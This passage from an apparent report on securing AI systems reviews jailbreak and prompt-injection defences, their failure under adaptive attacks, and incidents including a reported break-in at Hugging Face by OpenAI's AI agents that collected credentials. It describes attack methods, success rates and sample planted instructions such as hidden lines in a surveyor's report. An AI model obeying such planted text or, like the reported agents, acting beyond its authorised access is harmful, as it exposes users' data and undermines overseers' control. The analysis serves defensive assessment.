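Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to word *i* given the words before it. Suppose four words have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 20, 1 in 5 and 1 in 10. The inverses multiply to 10,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of that, 10. Replacing the last word with a string that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises the perplexity to 100.

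A high perplexity score doesn't necessarily mean an attack, since a typo can also raise it. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the older language model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but the misspelt "This film is goodd" gets 1,045.

The idea of filtering prompts this way dates from 2023, when researchers had just learned to automate jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of the adversarial suffixes from one such attack had a perplexity above 1,000. The pair also found that a perplexity threshold alone could cause many false alarms, as the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) notes, so they added a classifier that also considered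 the prompt's length.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five small open models. One scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in windows of ten tokens so that a long prompt couldn't dilute a short attack. Without a filter, the attack worked up to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The windowed filter caught every attack but also flagged 9% of ordinary requests. The whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of attacks and flagged 6% of ordinary requests.

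Jain and colleagues then let the attacker take the filter into account. The attack usually stopped working before it could get past the windowed filter reliably, although the best version passed it 32% of the time. They called the defence promising but warned that better methods of optimising text might change the result.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated fixed attacks from natural prompts, but adaptive attacks had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts. Any threshold low enough to block the adaptive attacks would also have blocked nearly all the natural prompts.

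Many attackers don't need to adapt. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, and ran them against six open-weight models with a perplexity filter at five thresholds. The filter detected nothing in 3,000 records, because the prompts were fluent English. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes perplexity filters as suitable only for attacks that a person couldn't read, and warns that one threshold may not suit every topic. A filter calibrated on English might also flag genuine letters written partly in te reo Māori, so a New Zealand agency would have to measure false alarms on its own correspondence.

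On this evidence, ASD was right to drop perplexity from its control. However, an agency that installed a perplexity filter in 2024 would have followed the standard and still had little protection against malicious prompts written in fluent sentences.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the problem extends beyond perplexity filtering. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods adapted to each defence. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The team used three kinds of automated attack, all of which repeatedly tried an input, scored the result and revised the input, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human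 participants.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screening text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
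| Checking the input with a hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought all three defences were excellent.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences. They also allowed the attacker a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how much a real attacker would need. Against the detectors, the automated attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Hiding exact scores, as the Australian ISM recommends for models in general, would probably slow this attack. But people with much less feedback did at least as well. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of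 the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Newer models

Developers have since made the models themselves more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to plant instructions in emails, code and web pages that AI agents would read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants knew more about each agent's task than most real attackers would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

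A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The observed 63.0% suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

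A model's apparent resistance to attack also depends on the attacker used to test it. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried two of the best published automated attacks on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Neither attack succeeded in any of 560 test cases, even with ten attempts at each. The researchers then used a more effective method to train a small open-weight model as an attacker. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna, which it had not encountered in training.

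### Image classifiers and certified robustness

An applicant could alter a photograph to mislead the insurer's model for rating roofs, even though the model doesn't read instructions. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate misleading images during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Nasr and colleagues note that this makes a model meaningfully more robust only if the developers keep generating new attacks against it as it learns, and only against the kinds of attack they generate. Adversarial training also tends to make the model perform worse on ordinary images.

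Certified robustness is stronger because it comes with a mathematical proof. For a given image *x*, the proof guarantees that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The measure *R*(*ε*) described earlier counts only the changes that a particular attack finds, while a certificate covers all changes up to size *ε*, including those nobody has thought of. The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that the original answer was right. It also doesn't cover larger changes, so a certificate against faint changes to the pixels would not stop an applicant from sending a photograph of the neighbour's roof.

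One way to get a certificate is to classify many randomly altered copies of the input and take a majority vote. The proof requires enough votes to show, with statistical confidence, that the winning answer has a probability above one half. In the method Pratap and colleagues describe, if all *N* copies agree, the lower bound on that probability is 0.025^(1/*N*). Five copies give 0.48, which is too low, and six give 0.54.

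Some defences for text also come with certificates. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit of *d*, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the attacker only added a string of up to *d* tokens to the end, one of the versions is the original harmful request, and the filter is as likely to catch it as it would be without the attack. The proof is valid, but fluent jailbreaks do not meet its condition. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, these jailbreaks succeeded 13.2% of the time with the defence and 13.3% without it, however much of the prompt the defence deleted. Another defence with a conditional guarantee raised the jailbreaks' success rate on one model from 24% to 38%. Assessors should therefore check which attacks a certificate covers.

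### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some designers now assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and try to limit the consequences. In a system called CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot change the program. The system also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every action, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

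Suppose an employee of the insurer asks the assistant to summarise a surveyor's report and email the summary to the applicant. The program has three steps: read the report, summarise it, and send the summary to the applicant. If the report contains a hidden instruction to send the customer database to a stranger, the assistant won't send it, because the program has no such step.

On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injections of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It also processed nearly three times as much text. A simpler system, Progent, checks each action against a list of rules. In a retest by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better (2.6%). This result is encouraging, but the test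 was small, with one weak model and one handwritten attack, and much less thorough than the tests of the 12 defences.

*INFUSE* (2026), however, tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that run computer commands, using five models. It found no clear reduction in successful attacks in nine of ten comparisons. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but the result shows that copying a design's principle isn't enough. The protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a case in which one agent passes on text from a database and the next agent treats it as a trusted request.

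Restricting actions doesn't make the information true, either. If the hidden line is "record the roof as new", the second model may still put that in its summary, even though every step of the program runs as planned. The attacker may also want an action that the agent needs to be able to take, such as marking emails as read. In one competition scenario, an email assistant did this to a message about a contract deadline.

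Human approval helps with some of these cases if the approver can check the facts independently. A claims officer who sees only the assistant's summary of the report will probably approve the payment. The housing agency's model only rates cases, so the equivalent safeguard is to have a caseworker read the original request before the rating affects how long a family waits.

### What this means for standards

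The Australian ISM contains both kinds of control. Its control on evaluating prompts is meant to detect attacks, while newer ones limit the harm. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate now recommends that an agent's tools have no more access than both the user and the task allow, and that organisations keep a register of each agent's owner, tools, permissions and data.

An assessor could check the detection control by submitting known attack prompts. The experiments suggest that this would reveal a missing or broken filter but little else. Spotlighting would have passed at 1%, and GPT-5.6-Terra at 0%. A more useful test report would state the date, what the testers knew about the defences and how many attempts they made. It would also need regular updating, which is why the organisers of the public competition planned to repeat the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)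 lists further rounds up to August 2026.

Permissions are easier to assess because the assessor doesn't need to know the latest attack. They can assume the attacker fully controls the model's output, then try the forbidden actions directly. If the insurer's assistant has no access to the payment system, it can't pay a claim, whatever the wording of a surveyor's report.

This is also where New Zealand's existing standards are most useful. General standards have no control that really corresponds to adversarial inputs, but least privilege is one of the NCSC's ten minimum standards, and an agency can apply it to an AI agent as it would to an employee. An agency loses most of this protection if it gives its assistant a senior manager's login for convenience. CyberScoop reports that agencies from New Zealand and four other countries issued joint guidance on AI agents. GovCIO Media's *What New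 Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes the guidance's warning that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

Defenders of filters can reply that a control can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence has value if it greatly increases the computing an attacker needs, and Nasr and colleagues, despite their results, call detectors "useful—but limited" because they block some unsophisticated attacks. False alarms are also more tolerable if the filter sends documents to staff instead of rejecting them. At the 9% rate from 2023, staff at an insurer that received 1,000 documents a day would read about 90 of them, which might be acceptable.

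This is a good argument for keeping filters, but it assumes that each attacker must do the extra work. The attacking model trained by Yin and colleagues worked on models it had not been trained against, so one person could do that work and many others could reuse the result. A filter is therefore likely to help most against an applicant who copies an old trick from a forum and has one chance to use it. It will help much less against someone who can practise on a similar system and send the finished attack to thousands of organisations.

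## What incidents show

Researchers chose the models for attackers to work on in these experiments, but attackers elsewhere can use any route that works. In most well-documented incidents involving AI, they used stolen credentials, tampered software or someone's legitimate access, and didn't have to deceive a model or poison its training data.

The comparison below covers six incidents from 2024 to 2026 and the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, which did not involve AI. The relevant questions for each are what kind of attack it was, which control applied, whether the victim was known to meet a standard, and whether the control would have stopped the attack.

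### SolarWinds, a conventional comparison

In 2020, attackers added their own code to updates for Orion, a network management program that SolarWinds sold to companies and government agencies. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They had access to the system that built the updates from source code, so they could insert the code before SolarWinds signed the updates. As many as 18,000 customers installed them, and any who checked the digital signature would have found it valid.

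SolarWinds had said publicly that it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. NIST doesn't certify organisations against the framework, so this was the company's own judgement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, alleging that its security statement had misled investors, but dropped the case in 2025 before a court decided whether the statement was true.

General standards cover secure software development, but a company could carefully review every change to its source code and still miss code that someone adds during the build. Building the software twice in separate environments and comparing the results would probably have revealed the added code. SolarWinds adopted this measure afterwards.

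### LiteLLM: a compromised library

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the group had obtained the maintainer's PyPI credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March, through several other developer tools, to a package from the communications company Telnyx on 27 March.

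PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after about three hours. Developers and automated systems download the library about 3.4 million times a day, or roughly 425,000 times in three hours, though many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. The malicious releases exposed credentials at about 2,500 companies, according to a report by the security firm Check Point, summarised in *AI security incidents expose new criminal tradeoffs* (Lagonsin, 2026).

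This was an AI supply-chain attack because the victims imported a library for their AI systems, but the same method would have worked with a library for drawing charts.

TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website described the company as certified to ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period of months. TechCrunch reported that a compliance company called Delve had handled the earlier certification. Someone had already questioned Delve's work in an anonymous online post, and Delve had replied that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the reports.

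Six days after the attack, LiteLLM announced that it would recertify to both standards. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, wrote that the company was also looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later declared the recertification complete but mentioned only the SOC 2 report. Because doubts remain about the earlier certification process, the case is weak evidence about ISO/IEC 27001 itself. It does give customers a good reason to ask who carried out an audit and what they examined.

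Customers who compared a malicious package with the hash on PyPI would have found a match, because the attackers had published it with genuine credentials. Customers would have been safe if they had pinned the exact version their software used or waited a day before installing new releases. The NZISM's recommendation to review or test software before production use supports both measures, if an agency applies it to every update.

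But patching is one of the NCSC's ten minimum standards, and an organisation that installs every update immediately is more exposed to an attack like this. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates by a day or two and let staff approve urgent security fixes sooner. LiteLLM could also have followed the ordinary practice of least privilege and kept its publishing credentials where the scanner couldn't reach them.

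### Model files that run code

Hugging Face runs the best-known public site for sharing models and datasets. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on the site whose pickle files would run malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for this kind of code, but its scanner didn't flag these two. The attackers had packed them in an unusual format, and the files were partly broken. The scanner failed on them, but Python would run the malicious instructions before reaching the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models soon after ReversingLabs reported them.

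ReversingLabs thought the files were probably a test of the technique, and it named no victim whose compliance could be examined. Scanning content with several antivirus engines, as the NZISM recommends, might have failed in the same way, but following Australia's ISM-2072, on non-executable formats, would have stopped the attack even if nobody recognised the malicious code.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

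In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited flaws in how the company processed uploads, and the agents then collected credentials and reached several internal systems over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

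So AI carried out this attack, and it came in through an AI supply chain. It wasn't data poisoning, because the attacker used the dataset to attack the computer that processed it and didn't have to influence any model's training.

Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, which is the most important finding for organisations that import models. It was more definite about its own software packages, which it "verified clean". A company can rebuild its own packages and compare them, but doing the same for models that other people trained and uploaded would be much harder.

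If the housing agency had downloaded its language model that weekend, checking the file against the hash on the same site would have given little assurance, because an intruder able to replace the file might also have replaced the hash. The agency would have needed a hash from elsewhere, such as the publisher's own website or a record of an earlier download. Under Australia's ISM-2086, developers verify the source and integrity of models, but the control doesn't specify that the evidence should come from somewhere other than the download site.

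Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. A thief could use a token that permits uploads to replace an organisation's model under the organisation's own name, and a token that permits downloads could be enough to copy private weights. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data, so a customer with a private model there would have had to plan for possible weight theft.

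An importer can also have similar flaws in its own systems, because some datasets come with code that runs when someone loads them. The housing agency should therefore treat datasets as covered by the NZISM's advice on blocking active content, and open new ones on a machine that holds no valuable credentials.

The controls that applied to Hugging Face were mostly general: isolating untrusted files, limiting what each machine can reach, and monitoring. The company's monitoring detected the intrusion as an anomaly. Better isolation would probably have confined it to one machine. A requirement to verify the source of every dataset, as in the Australian ISM, would be of little use to a site that exists to accept files from almost anyone. The disclosure doesn't mention any security standard that Hugging Face met.

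### Binance and its internal AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Binance's report, traces the theft to June, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team searched for an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

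In September, the attackers offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool on 20 October to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

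The hackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denied it.

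The AI tool made this theft unusual, but the attackers were after money, and Constantin's account doesn't depend on any weakness specific to machine learning. The theft seems more like misuse of a trusted tool's access than an attack on a model, though the attackers could have used prompt injection at that step.

Binance announced ISO 27001 certification for its operations in France, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and by December 2023 it had added Turkey and completed a SOC 2 audit. It also had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, as FF News reported. According to a report carried by MEXC, another exchange, that certificate covers both Binance's internal use of AI and its customer-facing systems.

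The AI certificate is the more relevant of these because the hijacked tool was internal. Binance's security chief had described AI governance as, in practice, "ensuring our AI behaves as intended". An AI tool could behave as intended and still be dangerous if the person giving it instructions was using a stolen computer. The ISO 27001 certificates are harder to interpret because a certificate for operations in Bahrain might not cover the wallet team's laptops or the service that authorises transfers.

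Two Australian controls are relevant to this case. One limits an agent's tools to the access that both the user and the task require, and could have stopped the attackers from moving from one engineer's computer to the wallet developers' systems. The other, ISM-2113, requires human approval for sensitive actions by AI applications. It might also have stopped the attackers on 20 October, provided the approver wasn't using a computer they controlled. It wouldn't have applied on 29 October, when they ran an ordinary script with stolen credentials. At that point, the useful control was the conventional one of having a second person approve very large transfers on a separate system.

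### A leaked model

In January 2024, an anonymous account posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Meta's first LLaMA model had spread in a similar way in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

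The Mistral leak was weight theft because an employee copied the parameters without permission. It didn't require a break-in, since Mistral had given the file to the employee's organisation.

Mistral didn't name the customer, so outsiders can't tell whether that customer met a security standard. The NZISM's rule that agencies MUST hold users accountable for the data they transfer would have covered a leak like this in a ministry, and might have deterred it. Mistral would have prevented the leak by keeping the weights on its own servers, as RAND expects at SL2, and letting customers send queries. But a supplier that does this loses some business, because some customers want to run the model on their own machines to keep their data on site.

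### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic blamed three Chinese AI companies for campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

This was model extraction by distillation, and it relied on answers that anyone able to query the model could get. The fake accounts were ordinary fraud, but blocking all of them would not have removed the weakness, because a real customer can also train a copy on the answers.

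The campaigns varied greatly in size. The one attributed to DeepSeek would have needed only about 215 accounts at the overall average of about 700 exchanges per account. A campaign that small would be far harder to notice among millions of customers than one of 13 million exchanges.

Anthropic had announced certification to ISO/IEC 42001 a year earlier. That standard requires a company to manage the risks of its AI, which it can do without preventing every attempt at copying. The closest specific control is Australia's ISM-2090, on query limits, but copiers with thousands of accounts can get round such limits. Checks on who opens an account would have made the campaigns more expensive.

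Copiers can get around account checks by using other people's accounts. The Check Point report describes an operation that harvested almost 3,000 valid API keys and other credentials in about seven weeks and supplied them to services that pool access and hide the buyer's identity. If each of 3,000 keys allowed 200 queries a day, a copier could collect 600,000 answers a day through honest customers' accounts. An organisation that protects its own API keys, as any general standard calls for, therefore also helps protect its supplier's model.

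### Ordinary failures and AI-specific ones

The table compares the cases. Its fourth column records what the victim or others had said publicly, which doesn't establish that the systems involved were in scope.

| Incident | Attack | Main failure | Standard | Control most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Conventional supply-chain attack | Compromised build system | Said it followed the NIST framework | Comparing two separate builds |
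| LiteLLM, 2026 | AI supply-chain attack | Stolen publishing credentials | ISO 27001 and SOC 2, later redone or under way | Fixed versions or a delay, for customers |
| Model files, 2025 | AI supply-chain attack | Files that can run code | No known victim | A format without executable code |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI supply-chain attack, carried out by AI | Unsafe processing of uploads | None mentioned in its disclosure | Isolation and least privilege |
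| Binance, 2026 | Conventional theft, with a hijacked AI tool | Malware and stolen credentials | ISO 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Separate approval of large transfers |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weight theft | Insider at a customer | Customer not named | Keeping the weights on Mistral's servers |
| Distillation, 2026 | Model extraction | Useful answers available to copiers | ISO/IEC 42001 | None alone; account checks would have helped |

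Excluding SolarWinds, five of the six incidents resulted from ordinary failures, and only the distillation campaigns exploited a weakness specific to AI. The count changes if incidents are classified by how the attack arrived instead of what went wrong. Four of the six came through the supply or querying of AI: LiteLLM, the model files, the break-in at Hugging Face and the distillation campaigns.

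The first count is more useful for choosing controls, because malicious code in a model file calls for the same remedy as other malicious code, which is to keep untrusted files from running anything. But the second count matters for deciding where to apply those controls. A security team that inspects every program its staff install could easily let a data scientist download a model or dataset unchecked, because it thinks of these as data.

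The cases give some support to the official view that security fundamentals are the best defence, because fundamentals would have prevented or limited most of the incidents. They also show that a certified organisation can still lack the particular measure it needs, as Binance did when it lost $6.3 billion.

### New Zealand

None of these incidents happened in New Zealand. NCSC NZ handled 369 incidents of potential national significance in the year to June 2026, according to its announcement of the *Cyber Threat Report 2026*. It linked 162 of them to criminal or financially motivated attackers, and classed four as highly significant, as many as in the previous ten years combined. The announcement describes AI as a tool for attackers and names no attack on a New Zealand organisation's model or training data.

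Some may still have occurred. The announcement groups incidents by severity and type of attacker, so the 369 could include a model theft that readers can't identify. Organisations also can't report attacks they haven't noticed.

One new threat in the announcement is a North Korean IT worker who secretly obtained remote work with a New Zealand business. The NCSC is concerned about sanctions, espionage and extortion, and doesn't connect the threat to AI models. But a person hired under a false identity to maintain a company's data systems could also use a company-issued login to copy a weights file or add false training records.

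### What case reports leave out

None of the six incidents involved poisoned training data or an adversarial input, but these attacks could be happening unnoticed. The theft of a billion dollars is obvious within minutes, while the owner of a model may never learn that it has a backdoor. If someone had filed the 200 false cases about one landlord at a real housing agency, the families would have waited longer, but the agency would probably have had no incident to report.

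Much of the public evidence on prompt injection consists of demonstrations. The Check Point report lists several from 2026, including a single crafted link that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot's search leak files and a self-propagating injection in Microsoft Word's Copilot. These show that products on sale had the weakness, but not how often criminals used it. A victim whose assistant leaked a file might not be able to tell that a hidden instruction caused it.

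Reporting is also selective. Hugging Face and Binance had strong reasons to explain what happened, because customers depended on them and the incidents couldn't be kept quiet for long. A home insurer that found a copy of its pricing model at a rival might prefer to say nothing. Anthropic is the main source on the campaigns against it, and it competes with the companies it accused. Its figures may well be right, but outsiders can't see enough of its traffic to check them.

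Early reports can also change. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it didn't know who was behind it and hadn't finished checking customer data. Someone who classified the case that week would have listed the attacker as unknown and probably assumed it was a criminal. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The most serious limitation is that a list of victims leaves out companies that resisted an attack. The theft from Binance, despite its certificates, is therefore almost no evidence of whether certified companies are safer on average. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies are certified, and certification halves the yearly chance of a serious breach from 2% to 1%. About nine certified companies and two uncertified ones would then have a breach each year. More than 80% of the victims would be certified, even though certification had prevented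 about nine other breaches.

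## What surveys and supervisors find in practice

Financial supervisors in Australia and surveyors in Britain have found that many organisations use AI without having adapted their security controls to it. Surveys and inspections show how ordinary organisations protect their AI systems, whereas incident reports cover organisations where something went wrong. New Zealand's government collects security self-assessments from its agencies but publishes very little about the results.

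### APRA's review of large financial firms

The most useful evidence comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees. In late 2025 it examined how a selected group of the largest firms used and managed AI. In a letter to the whole industry on 30 April 2026, APRA (2026) described the weaknesses these firms shared.

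All of the firms were adopting AI, and APRA saw uses moving from internal productivity tools to applications that deal with customers. Most firms recognised that APRA's existing standards apply to AI, but few had put this into practice. Firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology", which left gaps in how they monitored models after deployment, managed changes to them and retired them.

Treating AI as ordinary technology adds little risk of weight theft if the firm keeps track of the weights file. An insurer that retires a pricing model but leaves its weights on an old server has failed even at ordinary asset management. The approach is riskier for data poisoning and model extraction, which don't look like ordinary intrusions.

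APRA also found that the firms' systems for managing identity and access had not yet adjusted to AI agents. Firms built these systems for employees, who join, change jobs and leave. A bank can't properly limit an agent's permissions if the agent has no identity of its own. For example, if a bank's AI loan assistant reads applications through a loan officer's account, an applicant who hides an instruction in a payslip could use everything that officer can access, and the log would show the officer's name.

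The firms' security testing had gaps in how it covered the AI they were introducing and attackers who use AI. APRA lists prompt injection, data leakage, insecure integrations and manipulation of AI agents among the common attack routes, but it doesn't mention data poisoning or model extraction. Perhaps the firms had not experienced those attacks, or their tests would not have found them.

Many firms also had no technical means of stopping staff from using AI tools outside the approved controls, and relied on written policies or on detecting the use afterwards. An insurer in this position could show an auditor a policy against pasting claims data into a public chatbot even if staff were doing it every day.

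Some firms also depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few firms had tested how they would replace a critical provider. Contracts with suppliers often lacked specific terms on audit rights, changes to the model, notice of incidents or data handling. Firms often couldn't tell which foundation model (a general model that others build on) a product used, or where that model's training data came from.

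APRA expects firms to map their whole AI supply chain and to negotiate enough transparency to understand how a model behaves. That would help a bank find out which of its products depend on a compromised model. It would help less with poisoned training data, since a supplier can't disclose what it doesn't know about its own data. If Australia's largest banks have trouble getting this information, a New Zealand housing agency that buys a few licences will probably get less.

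The finding on assurance, meaning the checks a firm uses to see whether its controls work, matters most for standards. APRA found that firms relied on point-in-time checks and samples, which work poorly for a model that changes. If an auditor tests a model in March and the supplier updates it in April, the audit result describes a model the firm no longer uses. Samples of a model's answers also miss rare behaviour, as spot checks of training data do. If a backdoor affects one in 10,000 of the home insurer's quotes, an auditor who reviews 200 has about a 2% chance of seeing an affected one.

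Few firms had continuous monitoring that would promptly detect drift, bias or a failed control. An insurer that monitored every quote would capture the affected ones, but it would still need a way to recognise them as wrong. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. Many boards did not yet know enough to question management effectively, and APRA thought they relied too much on vendors' presentations. A standard under which a senior executive accepts the remaining risk works badly if the executive learns about that risk from the company selling the product.

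These findings deserve more weight than those of a voluntary survey, because a supervisor can ask follow-up questions and firms have strong reasons not to mislead it. But APRA doesn't say how many firms it examined, and it uses words like "few" and "many" to describe how common each weakness was. Readers therefore can't calculate a failure rate from the letter or use it to measure progress next year. APRA also deliberately chose large firms, which probably have bigger security teams than smaller firms but may also have more AI systems to secure.

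### What this means for New Zealand's banks

Australian groups supervised by APRA own New Zealand's four largest banks, ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac. APRA doesn't name the firms in its review, but its sample of the largest Australian banks very likely included some of these parents. A New Zealand subsidiary that uses its parent's AI tools, suppliers or login systems probably shares the parent's weaknesses. It should also benefit when the parent fixes them, since APRA has said it will take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage the risks adequately.

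The letter doesn't mention New Zealand, though, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand supervises the subsidiaries, some of which may run their own models under their own controls. The letter gives the Reserve Bank good reason to ask the four banks the same questions, but it doesn't show how they would answer. It is even less informative about Kiwibank, which is New Zealand-owned, and about government agencies.

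After the letter, APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, held nine roundtables in June and July 2026 with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) summarises the discussions. Participants unanimously stressed security fundamentals, such as patching, access controls, monitoring and tested backups. They also worried that many firms depend on the same cloud and AI providers.

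The roundtables are weaker evidence about practice than the April letter, even though far more firms took part, because people described their own preparations in front of their regulators and competitors. The discussions were also mostly about attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI models. The paper includes questions for boards to ask about patching, recovery and shared suppliers, but none about training data or limits on queries to a model. An appendix does list the Australian guidance on AI supply chains.

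The regulators want firms to move beyond awareness and produce evidence, such as backups that staff have restored and escalation plans they have rehearsed. The same principle applies more widely, and for the insurer's pricing model the equivalent evidence would be the results of an attempt to copy it.

### Surveys of practitioners

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that asked people who build models about security. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders at the 28 organisations they interviewed lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Bieringer and colleagues, who studied small companies, found that practitioners often did not clearly distinguish attacks on models from other security threats.

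*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, which included poisoning and adversarial inputs. The paper also warns that people who don't separate model security from general IT security can overestimate what established measures do. APRA's supervisors found much the same habit in large financial firms years later.

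Kakkad and colleagues also ran their own online survey of only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. They concluded that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no such difference. The data barely support this conclusion, though it is plausible. They ran six tests, and the two for security gave *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.035, against 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning. A common correction for running six tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result would meet.

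### Surveys of businesses

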